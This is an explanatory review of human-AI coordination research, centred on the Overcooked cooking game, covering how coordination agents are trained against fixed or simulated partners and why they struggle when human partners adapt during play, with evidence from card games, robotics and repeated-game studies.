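# Trained agents and human partners who keep adapting during play

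## The cooking game, the trained agents and the meaning of a changing partner

Human-AI coordination is the study of how people and artificial agents work together on a shared task. Much of the research uses games in which a person and a computer-controlled player share a score, usually without being able to talk or having practiced together. The trained AI player is called the agent, and the person or program it plays with is called the partner. Zero-shot coordination is coordination with a partner who played no part in the agent's training.

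Most of the research tries to prepare agents for people who differ in skill and habit, but people also change as they play. Somebody who plays for half an hour learns the controls, finds a shorter route to the pots and drops a plan that the agent keeps disrupting. Some of these changes happen within an episode, which is one game of fixed length, and others build up over a session, which is all the episodes one person plays in a sitting. The usual training methods do little to prepare agents for either kind of change because of how researchers set up the game and the training.

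### The kitchen

The standard test is a simplified version of Overcooked, a 2016 video game about cooking in a shared kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because existing environments were not designed to make coordination hard. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that have since used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination.

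Two cooks move around a small grid. To make a soup, they fetch three onions from a dispenser and put them in a pot, which cooks for 20 timesteps. One cook brings a dish, fills it and carries it to the serving counter. Each delivery gives both players the same 20-point reward. At each timestep, both players act at once, each choosing one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the player. An episode usually lasts 400 timesteps, so a team that delivers ten soups in an episode scores 200.

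Studies use different versions of the game, so their raw scores are hard to compare. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used tomatoes and episodes of 540 timesteps. Zhang and colleagues gave their human players episodes of 200 timesteps, and several groups have added a choice of recipes.

The shared reward matters more than the cooking, because with it a wrong assumption about the other player can ruin an agent's plan. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, an agent that plans against a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, an agent that plans around a perfect partner expects 8, but the partner's mistake leaves the team with 1.

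Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, each with a different kind of difficulty, and most later work uses them. The table combines their descriptions of the kitchens with those in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026).

| Layout | The kitchen | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | Taking turns and keeping out of each other's way |
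| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook's side suits a different job | Doing the job one's own side favours, such as filling pots or delivering |
| Coordination Ring | A loop that both cooks have to travel | Agreeing on a direction of travel |
| Forced Coordination | A barrier between the cooks, so that neither can serve a soup alone | Handing over the right item at the right time |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a counter | Noticing that passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round |

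Coordination Ring gives the plainest example of a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if both players follow it. The cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but if they choose different directions, they meet face to face and one has to back up. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a convention as a pair of policies, each the best reply to the other. It calls two conventions incompatible when one player's policy from the first does not fit the other player's policy from the second.

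### How researchers train the agents

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. In these agents a neural network computes the probabilities. The agent plays, collects rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the return,

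$$J(\pi, \pi_P) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at timestep $t$, $\pi_P$ is the partner's policy and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Because the 20 points arrive only after a long chain of correct steps, researchers usually add small extra rewards during training, such as 3 points for putting an onion in a pot.

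That formula includes the partner's policy, so what counts as good play depends on the partner. The best response to a given partner is the policy that earns the highest return alongside them. This may mean splitting the work evenly with a skilled cook, or making the soup alone and staying out of the way if the partner wanders about.

Training these agents takes an enormous amount of play. Ahmad and colleagues trained each agent for ten million timesteps, or 25,000 full episodes, and Zhang and colleagues trained each for three billion timesteps. Carroll and colleagues had only about 18,000 timesteps of recorded human play per layout. People cannot serve as training partners at that scale, and the methods below differ mainly in what they use instead.

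The simplest substitute for a human partner is the agent itself. In self-play, copies of one policy control both cooks. This needs no human data and gives very high scores, since both cooks learn the same habits together. But the policy settles on one convention and never trains with another, a problem that Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, call "convention overfitting". Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a minimal example. Two players each send a 0 or a 1 and score a point if the symbols match. One training run may settle on "always 0" and another on "always 1". Each run earns a perfect score, but a player from the first run paired with a player from the second earns nothing.

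Population training replaces the copy with a varied set of simulated partners. In early versions the whole population learned together, and Strouse and colleagues argue that this pushes everyone towards playing alike. In their own version, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one before any training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. The different starting points produce different conventions, and the saved versions produce different levels of skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent as the best response to the pool, maximising the average of $J(\pi, \pi_P)$ over partners drawn from it. The agent and a simulated human delivered 10.6 soups per episode when the pool included the less skilled versions, and 4.7 when it did not.

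The conventions in such a pool can be easy to see. Zhang and colleagues examined their own pool in Coordination Ring at the moment when a cook stands in the bottom left corner, facing up and holding an onion. Some agents preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise lap, and others preferred to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one. An agent that trains with all of them has to be able to play with both kinds.

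The simulated human in these tests is a human proxy, a model that imitates recorded human play and stands in for people in training or tests. The usual technique is behaviour cloning, in which a network receives a description of the current situation and learns to predict which action the recorded person took. Carroll and colleagues collected roughly 16 games between pairs of people for each layout and divided them into two groups. They used one group to build a model for agents to train with and the other to build a separate model for testing the agents. Pairs of these proxies sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that forces a random action after three timesteps in one place. The proxies also scored well below the average person in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Zhang and colleagues still built their 2026 proxies from the same recordings,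 with nine training games for Forced Coordination. Apart from the rule against getting stuck, a proxy of this kind has no memory, so it responds to a given situation the same way at the end of a game as at the start.

### The partner as part of the environment

Frozen partners and memoryless proxies are convenient for a mathematical reason. Reinforcement learning was first worked out for a single player in an environment that answers each action with a new situation and a reward. In a kitchen with two cooks the next situation depends on two actions. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, a_H)$ be the probability that situation $s$ turns into $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ and the human takes action $a_H$. This is simply the rulebook of the kitchen. If the human follows a policy $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$, then from the agent's side the chance of reaching $s'$ is

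$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, a_H).$$

To find the probability of a result given only the agent's action, we multiply the probability of each action the human might take by the probability that it would lead to that result, then add the products. The total no longer depends on which action the human takes, so the problem has the form of a one-player game. Rewards can be averaged in the same way. Carroll and colleagues used this method to train an agent with their proxy, treating the proxy's choices as part of the game's dynamics and running an ordinary single-player algorithm.

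Garrido-Merchán explains when treating the other player as part of the environment is exact. If the other player's policy stays the same, the agent faces a single-player problem whose solution is the best response to that player. If the policy changes from episode to episode, $P$ changes with it, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is no longer guaranteed to settle on the right answer. The agent's environment is then non-stationary, meaning that it changes over time, so its past behaviour is no longer a reliable guide.

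Suppose, for example, that a pot holds two onions and the partner stands in front of it with a third. The agent can fetch a dish now so that it is ready when the soup is done. If the partner drops the onion in nine times out of ten, the pot starts cooking with probability 0.9, and fetching the dish is a good idea. If the partner then starts filling another pot first and drops the onion here only one time in ten, the probability falls to 0.1 and the trip is mostly wasted. The partner's policy $\pi_H$ has changed while the kitchen's rules $T$ have not, but $P$ combines the two, so the agent cannot tell from $P$ alone which has changed. If the agent has finished training, as agents in these studies generally have by the time they meet people, it keeps playing the best response to the partner's earlier behavior.

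Population training loosens the assumption a little, because the agent has to work out from play which partner it has drawn. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, represent what the agent doesn't know as a hidden variable that stands for the partner's style, skill and reaction speed. An agent whose network has a memory can infer some of this. Zhang and colleagues could predict a simulated partner's level of training from their agent's internal state, and the predictions grew more accurate as the episode went on. Papers often, and reasonably, call such an agent adaptive, but it adapts to which partner it has, and that partner's way of playing does not change. Ahmad and colleagues explicitly assume that the partner's policy is hidden but fixed for the whole episode. Carroll and colleagues had already listed the same assumption among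 the limits of their work, and noted that in reality people learn and adapt as they play.

### Fixed, switching and adaptive partners

A fixed partner's policy stays the same throughout the interaction, so the partner always has the same probability of taking each action in a given situation. In Coordination Ring, this could be a cook who always carries onions clockwise. A fixed partner can still act partly at random and react to events, for instance by stepping back whenever the agent blocks the way.

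A switching partner's policy changes for reasons unconnected with the agent's behaviour. For example, a cook might walk clockwise for half the game, then remember a friend's tip and walk anticlockwise from then on. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) describes a line of work that treats such a partner as moving among a finite number of stationary strategies, so the task is to detect which one the partner is using.

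An adaptive partner's policy changes in response to the agent's behaviour. For example, a cook might start out walking clockwise, collide with the agent three times, and then switch to the agent's direction. With a different agent, the same cook might have kept walking clockwise. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for this kind of change, in which other actors respond to a deployed policy and so change the environment it operates in.

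A method that works with fixed partners can fail with a partner who switches strategy, however many fixed partners it was trained with. Yu and colleagues prove that their method of generating simulated partners, each with private preferences, can in principle reproduce any human policy that is consistent and non-adaptive. This is a strong result about the variety of partners, but it does not cover partners who change during play.

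An agent that gives old evidence full weight can be slow to recognise that its partner has changed. Suppose a clockwise walker steps clockwise 90 per cent of the time and an anticlockwise walker 10 per cent, and the agent starts with no idea which it has met. Every clockwise step multiplies the odds in favour of a clockwise walker by nine, so after ten of them the odds are about 3.5 billion to one. If the cook then reverses direction, it takes ten anticlockwise steps to bring the odds back to even. After a hundred clockwise steps it takes a hundred, which is a quarter of an episode. This calculation is correct if the partner never changes, but an agent whose partner does change has to give old evidence less weight, and training with frozen partners never rewards it for doing so.

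Tracking the switches is still not enough when the partner is adapting. Suppose an agent quickly notices when the cook changes direction and does the same. If the two meet head on and the cook turns round to be helpful, the agent turns round as well, and they meet again on the other side of the ring. Biswas and colleagues warn that an agent that treats the human's policy as fixed can set off further shifts in that policy, and the pair may oscillate or drift without settling on any convention. They also measured a version of this problem in a kitchen where the two players must silently agree on one of three recipes. Five existing methods succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with fixed partners, but only between 35 and 56 per cent of the time with partners that adapted. The adaptive partners were themselves trained programs that tended to wait and see which recipe the other player chose,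 and the agents too often waited as well. People may adapt in other ways, so the size of the drop is specific to that setup, but the deadlock is real and can occur without any human error.

The opposite failure also occurs. An agent that has learned to stay put in the ring until the other cook gives way will do well with accommodating people, but it will stand there indefinitely if its partner never yields.

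Garrido-Merchán shows that if the other player's choices depend on a finite memory as well as on the current situation, the agent's problem becomes stable again once that memory counts as part of the situation. The cook who turns round after three collisions, for example, follows a constant rule, and what changes is the count of collisions in the cook's head. But the agent cannot see the count and has to infer it, while each of its own moves may add to it.

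## How people change while they play

A cook who delivers more soups in the tenth episode than in the first may have changed in several ways. The cook may have got better at the game itself, for example by learning to face the pot before pressing "interact". The cook may have learned the agent's habits, such as the route it takes to the serving counter. The cook and the agent may have switched roles, so that the cook now delivers while the agent fills the pots. Or the cook may have adopted a different convention, such as walking clockwise round the ring.

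An agent can mostly keep its plan when the cook gets quicker with the controls. It has to switch jobs when the cook takes over the deliveries, and change direction when the cook turns round. Any of the four changes can raise the team's score, so they cannot be told apart from the score alone. Some of the best measurements therefore come from card games and robotics, where researchers recorded more than the score.

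### Getting better at the game

When Liang and colleagues tested their agents with people, scores rose with the number of trials. Nearly half of the participants (49.5 per cent) called themselves Overcooked novices, so they had plenty of room to improve. But people in such a test are learning the controls, the kitchen and the agents at once, so a rising score does not show how much each kind of learning contributes.

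*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) compared people playing with each other and people playing with a self-play agent. Each person played 20 episodes in Cramped Room with the same partner. The 18 pairs of people improved steadily, while the 23 people who played with the agent showed no significant change in the number of soups their team delivered. McDonald and Gonzalez think these people probably kept learning too, but that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid their progress. The pairs of people had to work out a shared strategy from scratch, so their improvement reflects both that process and growing skill.

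The speed of learning also depends on the game. In a second study, McDonald and Gonzalez had people play 30 single points of a volleyball video game against an agent or another person. They measured skill by the length of each rally and found little or no improvement, which they attributed to the game's precise timing and unintuitive physics.

This learning makes it harder to compare agents. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight episodes with each of four agents, in random order so that no agent gained by always coming last. This makes the comparison fairer, but each agent's average still mixes people in their first minutes of play with people who have played for a quarter of an hour.

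### Learning a partner's habits

Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, studied this kind of learning with a simplified version of the card game The Mind. Two players each hold cards from a deck numbered 1 to 100 and must play them all in ascending order, without talking or taking turns. Hands grow from one card each at the first level to ten each at the last, for a total of 110 cards in a game. Playing a card while the other player still holds a lower one counts as an error. The only clue to the other player's hand is how long they wait. If the last card was 12 and you hold 42, a long silence suggests that the other player has nothing in the twenties.

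Each of the 150 participants played one game with one of five scripted players, so 30 people met each script. The "linear" player waits half a second for every number between the last card and its own lowest card, so it plays a 42 on a 12 after 15 seconds. The "Bayesian" player treats silence as evidence. It assumes that somebody holding card $k$, with card $c$ on the pile, will still be waiting after $t$ seconds with probability

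$$P(\text{still waiting}) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\tau\,(k-c)}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the tempo, initially half a second per number. After ten seconds of silence on a 12, somebody holding a 22 would still be waiting only 2 per cent of the time, and somebody holding an 82 would be waiting 92 per cent of the time. The Bayesian player combines these probabilities with its knowledge of which cards remain, and plays once it is at least 85 per cent sure that it holds the lower card. The linear and Bayesian players each came in two versions. One kept its tempo for the whole game, which makes it a fixed partner. The other moved its tempo estimate 30 per cent of the way towards the pace of each new card, which makes it an adaptive partner. The fifth script, "random", decided each second with a coin flip whether to play.

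Yang and colleagues tracked hesitation time and success rate over the game. Hesitation time is how long a player waits to play a card, divided by the gap between that card and the one before it. Success rate is the share of cards played without error. They used both measures because a player may make fewer errors only by slowing down out of caution, or may speed up only out of impatience and make more errors.

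People's success rates rose with all five scripted players. The clearest rise was with the fixed linear player, where the odds of playing a card correctly grew by about 6 per cent with each tenth of the game (p < 0.01). People also tended to hesitate less with the two Bayesian players, although neither trend was clearly different from zero (p = 0.08 and 0.35). Most of the individual trends are weak, so the main evidence is that success rose with every player. The rise with the random player cannot come from learning to read its silences, because its timing is unrelated to its cards. Some of the improvement with the other players may also be ordinary practice.

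When the script was adaptive, either it or the person could have caused the improvement, so Yang and colleagues counted each one's errors in the first and last thirds of their cards. People's error rate fell from 18.8 to 12.6 per cent with the linear script and from 14.6 to 10.7 per cent with the Bayesian one. The scripts' error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so people did most of the adapting.

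Yang and colleagues gave the same task to AI models. Three operated the game on screen in real time, and ten language models answered text prompts asking whether to wait or play. Some of the text-prompted models finished faster than people and made fewer errors. Over the course of a game, most models became either slower and more accurate or faster and less accurate. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, playing on screen, improved in both speed and accuracy, but neither trend was statistically significant. People were the only group whose success rose with every script.

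The evidence that people adapt is stronger than the evidence that the models cannot. GPT-6 Astra's error rate hardly changed with the adaptive linear player (9.5 to 9.4 per cent), but with the Bayesian one it fell from 10.0 to 7.2 per cent, proportionally about as much as people's did. Each model played only ten games with each script, so a modest trend would be hard to detect. The text-prompted models also could not look back over the whole game, because their prompts listed only the five most recent plays.

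People also changed their approach to suit the script. Yang and colleagues fitted several strategies to each game and found that people who played with the random or fixed linear player mostly behaved as if they waited about the same time before every card. A Bayesian strategy best fitted people who played with the other scripts. The models tended to keep one strategy whatever the script. Some people also tried to teach their partner, and one wrote, "Tried to get my partner to slow down by pausing between cards."

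### Changing role

The scores of McDonald and Gonzalez's human-agent teams stayed flat, but as the episodes went on, people delivered a larger share of the soups and left more of the onion work to the agent. This change brought no measurable gain, and people may simply have preferred delivering.

Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at role changes in *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*. They had a person and a robot cross a space together, joined by a leash. The team started with 60 points, lost one every second and gained 10 for each hidden virtual object it picked up. Only the robot had the objects' locations, and only the person could see the route and the remaining distance, so it made sense for each to lead at some moments and follow at others. The person could lead by pulling on the leash and follow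 by letting it go.

Researchers identified four types of interaction in videos of 18 participants: stable situations, sudden adaptations, gradual adaptations and active negotiations. An agent that expects its partner to switch cleanly from one role to another is prepared only for sudden adaptations. A gradual adaptation has no single moment of change to detect, and during a negotiation the roles are still undecided.

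In *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021), a person and a simulated robot both learned while working together to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift and break large rocks, while the person could move only small ones but had a better sense of what would fall. In the scenario behind the task, the robot lifts a large rock without anticipating that a smaller one will drop on the victim, and the person steps in to stop it. The person learns that the robot does not foresee falling rocks, and the robot can learn from its mistake by reinforcement learning during play. The results suggest that the robot learned better when the participant adapted more.

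Waiting is also a role, and if both players choose it they can deadlock. One of Yang and colleagues' participants reported a private rule of counting to five when the two seemed stuck, then playing. Such a rule would break the recipe deadlocks that Biswas and colleagues found, but an agent's partner may not have one. Most of Yang and colleagues' participants could describe their strategy only vaguely, and according to van Zoelen and colleagues, people often adapt without noticing. Asking people afterwards what they changed is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they did.

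### Moving to another convention

A bad result is one thing that makes people drop a plan. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle. Each player had five aircraft and decided once a minute how many to send to defend a carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI advisor recommended a number for defence and another a number for attack. Parakh and Feigh sorted each round into one of six strategies, five running from risk-seeking to loss-averse and one for erratic play, and checked whether the player's strategy changed in the next round. The strategies differed in quality, so they are not strictly conventions, but the changes show when people abandon one approach for another.

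After a game with a displayed score of zero, the fitted number of strategy changes was three times as high for players who had used the risk-seeking strategy as for those who had used the most cautious one (p = 0.045). It was nearly four times as high for players who had balanced attack and defence but immediately launched all their defenders together (p = 0.011). After a game with a positive score, the number of changes from the risk-seeking strategy was half as high. After very heavy losses, people tended to become more cautious.

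These figures come from counts of changes, and a strategy that many people use will produce more changes, so they are not the probability that a given player switches. The order of difficulty was also fixed, and an easier game followed every hard one unless the hard one was last. Some of the apparent reaction to losing may therefore be a reaction to the easier game.

After a bad game, people often changed the wrong thing. Players who had attacked early frequently attacked later the next time, even though the timing of defence affected the score more. They saw the result only at the end, after a series of decisions and suggestions from two advisors, so they had little way of knowing which decision was responsible. An agent that treats every change of plan as a considered response to its own behaviour would misread these players.

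Conventions in the strict sense are easier to measure in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which identifies every card of one colour or number in another player's hand. If someone plays a card that does not fit the stacks on the table, the team loses one of its three lives. Experienced players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. For example, they may share a rule that players hint only at cards that will eventually be played.

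In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often played cards would fail if hints had only their literal meaning, then subtracted the actual failure rate. For example, if the hints and the visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and three of them would succeed, the literal chance of failure is 5 in 8. If people who play such cards almost never fail, they must be learning more from the hints than their literal content. In 425 games played mostly by pairs of people, the predicted failure rate was 31.4 per cent and the actual rate was 5.3 per cent. The gap was smaller when people played with AI agents, with 39.1 per cent predicted and 22.7 per cent actual.

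The human-AI games used three agents. Full and Intentional chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, while Outer only passed on information the person lacked. People's plays failed 14.4 per cent of the time with Full and 34.4 per cent with Outer.

With either agent, people played cards whose literal risk was about 7 percentage points higher than that of the safest card in their hand. With Full this helped, because the safest card would have failed 22.5 per cent of the time. With Outer the safest card would have failed 35.8 per cent of the time, so the extra risk gained them almost nothing. On average, people kept reading extra meaning into hints that carried little of it. They did worse still on cards that no hint had pointed to. People playing with AI agents failed with such cards 84.3 per cent of the time, against a literal prediction of 72.2 per cent, while pairs of people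 failed 22.3 per cent of the time, against a prediction of 68.5 per cent.

People seem to have kept using a convention that did not fit their partner. They had little time to drop it, since the median participant played only two games. The figures are averages over whole games, so a person who did change would be hard to spot.

### Play with a person and play with an AI

People can also start out with a different strategy when they know that their partner is an AI. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested this in *Playing Against the Machine* with 234 people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they earned 30 points each, and if both defected, they earned 17 each. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other nothing. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, and everyone played seven games.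 Two groups of 54 people could chat with the other player before every round, with one group playing with the language model GPT-5.2 and the other with fellow participants.

Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best explained people's choices. Among people who played with another person, the most common was tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It accounted for 40 per cent of them and none of those who played with the AI. Unconditional cooperation accounted for 40 per cent of the people who played with the AI and 15 per cent of those who played with a person.

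Cooperation was so common that the estimates cannot reliably separate these strategies. A tit-for-tat player whose partner never defects behaves exactly like an unconditional cooperator, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. The two groups also played in different laboratories and had chat windows of different lengths. Still, people cooperated more with the AI from the first round of each game, before either side had moved, so the AI's moves in that game cannot explain the whole difference.

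People can play differently with an AI than with another person, which is a problem for Overcooked's human proxies because researchers build them from games between people. In the prisoner's dilemma, a proxy built that way would punish defection more often than people apparently do when they play with an AI. The Hanabi records suggest a similar risk, since a proxy copied from skilled human pairs would successfully play cards that people get wrong with an AI partner. It is uncertain whether Overcooked proxies misrepresent people as badly, because neither study compared the same people in the same kitchen with human and AI partners.

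People's expectations of an AI also change with experience. In a third group, people played with GPT-5.2 without chat. Both players cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in the first three games and in 52 per cent in the last three. The model started each game with no memory of earlier ones and opened by cooperating at least 98 per cent of the time, so the change came mainly from the people. A recording of their first few minutes would therefore be a poor guide to how they played at the end.

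### How fast the changes happen

The studies measured change over very different intervals, and each interval is only an upper limit on how long the change took. If a player's behaviour differs between one game and the next, the change may have taken a second.

| Change | Shortest interval with measured evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Getting better at the game | 20 Overcooked episodes in a session of about 15 minutes | How much of the gain is skill and how much is getting used to one partner |
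| Learning a partner's habits | One game of The Mind, between the first and last thirds of a player's 55 cards | How fast people relearn when the partner changes midway |
| Changing role | 20 Overcooked episodes; seconds or minutes on the leash, by van Zoelen and colleagues' definition | When within an Overcooked episode a person takes over a job |
| Moving to another convention | One naval battle to the next, each lasting up to seven minutes | How long people take to leave one convention for an equally good one |

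Overcooked studies are poorly suited to filling these gaps because their episodes are short. The 200-timestep episodes in *CooT* last about 40 seconds. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, partly to give the team time to adapt within an episode. But each participant played only one game with each agent, so the design cannot show what people learn about an agent from one episode to the next.

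People also differ in how readily they change. Robotics has formal models of this, such as the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, which Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) include in their review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*.

Changes over longer periods are even harder to study. In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen and colleagues use "co-adaptation" for changes over seconds to hours, which need not last, and "co-learning" for changes over hours to weeks, which persist. They argue that people and robots have to talk about what they have learned for it to carry over to new situations. The experiments above lasted little more than an hour at most, and players in most Overcooked studies cannot talk. These experiments cannot show whether a habit that someone forms with an agent in one session lasts until the next.

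## Why agents trained against fixed partners fail

Suppose an agent's training partner in Cramped Room always leaves the top right corner just before the agent carries a soup through it. The agent learns to take that route because it is short and the corner is always free. Nothing in training rewards the agent for checking the corner first. The route is a best response only while the partner keeps leaving the corner.

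A person might leave the corner for the first few soups and then start waiting there with a dish. The agent is now holding a soup with somebody in its way, which never happened in training. Training improves an agent's choices only in the situations that the agent and its partner reach. In any other situation the network still gives a probability for each of the six actions, but those probabilities are a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. The agent may push against the person for the rest of the game. If it does something odd instead, the person reacts, and the pair moves further from anything the agent has practised. Participants in Liang and colleagues' study described some agents moving onions around for no apparent purpose, and the researchers suspect that people's play had taken those agents into situations they hadn't met in training.

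Many agents also cannot detect that the person has changed. A policy of the form $\pi(a \mid s)$ chooses an action $a$ using only the current state $s$. It can react to what is visible, such as the dish in the person's hands, but a change of habit shows only over a series of moves, so the agent responds to the tenth collision exactly as it did to the first.

Carroll and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in agents that planned their moves using a model of the partner. To keep the planning manageable, the researchers made both players always choose the same action in the same situation. Whenever a pair returned to an earlier situation, it therefore repeated everything that had followed. Pairs often got stuck in these loops for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

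### A change at half-time

A guessing game shows how much memory can help an agent. In each of 400 rounds, the agent and a person choose left or right at the same time, and the team scores 1 point if their choices match. The person chooses left 90 per cent of the time for the first 200 rounds and right 90 per cent of the time after that.

An agent that trained with the person's first-half behaviour learns to go left every time, which earns 0.9 points per round. After half-time the same policy earns 0.1, so its average over the whole game is

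$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) = 0.5.$$

No other policy without memory does better. Every round looks the same to such an agent, so it can only go left with some fixed probability $p$. It earns $0.1 + 0.8p$ per round in the first half and $0.9 - 0.8p$ in the second, which averages 0.5 for any $p$.

Now let the agent remember one thing, the person's last move, and copy it. It scores whenever the person chooses the same side twice in a row, which happens with probability

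$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

This holds in both halves. The change causes only one bad round for the copying agent, the first after half-time, when its chance of matching falls to 0.18.

However, training with a frozen partner would not produce the copying agent. If the person favours left throughout, copying still earns 0.82, but always going left earns 0.90, so the learning algorithm steers the agent away from copying, which would have protected it.

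An agent has more clues about its partner in Overcooked than in this game, because it can see where the other cook is standing and what they are holding. An agent without memory can use those clues, and some of the agents in the first Overcooked study did.

### The first Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained only with other agents to agents trained with a model of human play. None of the trained networks had memory.

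The first group included a self-play agent, an agent from a population of three that trained with each other, and a planner. The researchers repeatedly replaced the weakest agent in the population with a modified copy of the best. The planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, looked at what the partner had done and planned again.

The main agent in the second group trained with a human proxy. When it trained with the proxy from the start, it tended to let the proxy do the cooking and never learned to play well, so the researchers began with self-play and gradually brought in the proxy in every layout except Forced Coordination. They also tested the proxy as a player, along with a planner that used the proxy to predict its partner.

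In simulation, each agent played 400-timestep games with the separate test proxy. The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners like themselves, but with this proxy they struggled to match even the plain imitation agent. The agent trained with a proxy did much better and came closer to the "gold standard", an agent trained with the test proxy itself.

The test proxy's policy never changed during a game, so the self-play agents failed in simulation entirely because they could not cope with a partner that differed from those they had trained with.

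The planner helps to explain that failure. It can plan from any situation, so unfamiliar situations should not lower its score, yet its score also dropped sharply with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues noticed that much of the loss seemed to come from the planner planning as if its partner would move as efficiently as possible, when human play is much slower. A wrong assumption about the partner can therefore lower the score by itself. Carroll and colleagues still left open the possibility that training in a wide enough range of situations would recover most of the lost performance, and they suggested training a single agent for arbitrary kitchens.

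Sixty people recruited online each played all five layouts, in the same order, with one type of agent (self-play, population or proxy-trained). Teams with the proxy-trained agent scored higher than the other teams in three layouts and about the same as the better of the other two groups in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, found an overall effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). Teams with the proxy-trained agent scored significantly higher than those with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the population agent (p < 0.01).

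This result depends partly on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, some because the recording was broken and others because the person was not trying to do the task. Many of the uncooperative players mostly watched the agent or got in its way, and the researchers suspect they were testing where it would break. When the researchers put the uncooperative games back into the analysis, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). People who provoke an agent to see what it does are also responding to its behaviour, so the main analysis leaves out one kind of adaptive partner.

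Carroll and colleagues describe several failures that they saw in the games, and they present their explanations as speculation:

- In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. People used both. The agent would stand waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one.
- In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually expected travel in one particular direction for each part of the task. They collided with people who went the other way and kept colliding until the person gave way.
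- In Cramped Room, these agents always carried a soup to the counter by the same route, even when a person in the top right corner was blocking it.

The proxy-trained agent had no memory either, but it was more flexible and used both pots, depending on the situation. In the ring, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to the pot but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions. It had practised both routes because its proxy partner had used both.

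People also adapted during an episode. In Cramped Room, they learned that the agent would not change its route, and they kept out of the corner. Carroll and colleagues guess that this partly explains why the differences between agents were smaller with people than in simulation, since the self-play agents, whose habits were opaque, had the most to gain from a partner who adapted to them.

The proxy-trained agent could not take advantage of its human partner's ability to learn, because the proxy it trained with never learned. An agent can save time by relying on the other cook to learn its route and stay clear of it, but only if it has trained with partners who learn. To improve on this agent, Carroll and colleagues suggested networks with a memory, or an explicit model of how people learn.

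### More varied partners

Later researchers gave their agents a memory and many more partners, but kept each partner fixed. Strouse and colleagues point out that because the partners in Fictitious Co-Play cannot learn, the agent has to adapt to them and cannot expect them to adapt to it.

Training with a varied pool of partners made a large difference when the agent played with unskilled partners. Paired with an untrained partner that acted almost at random, an agent trained this way delivered 8.6 soups per episode with its partner, compared with 1.0 for an agent whose pool contained only fully trained partners. Adding more partners to the pool helped only up to a point. With a human proxy, deliveries rose from 8.4 with a pool built from 4 self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

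Strouse and colleagues also tested the Fictitious Co-Play agent with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute episodes. People delivered more soups with it than with a self-play agent, a population agent or a proxy-trained agent (p < 0.001 for each), and they preferred it to all three. It also avoided one of the failures from 2019. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. But some participants complained about partners that got "stuck" until the person moved, and one wrote of the more chaotic partners, "I could not find a way to adapt to them."

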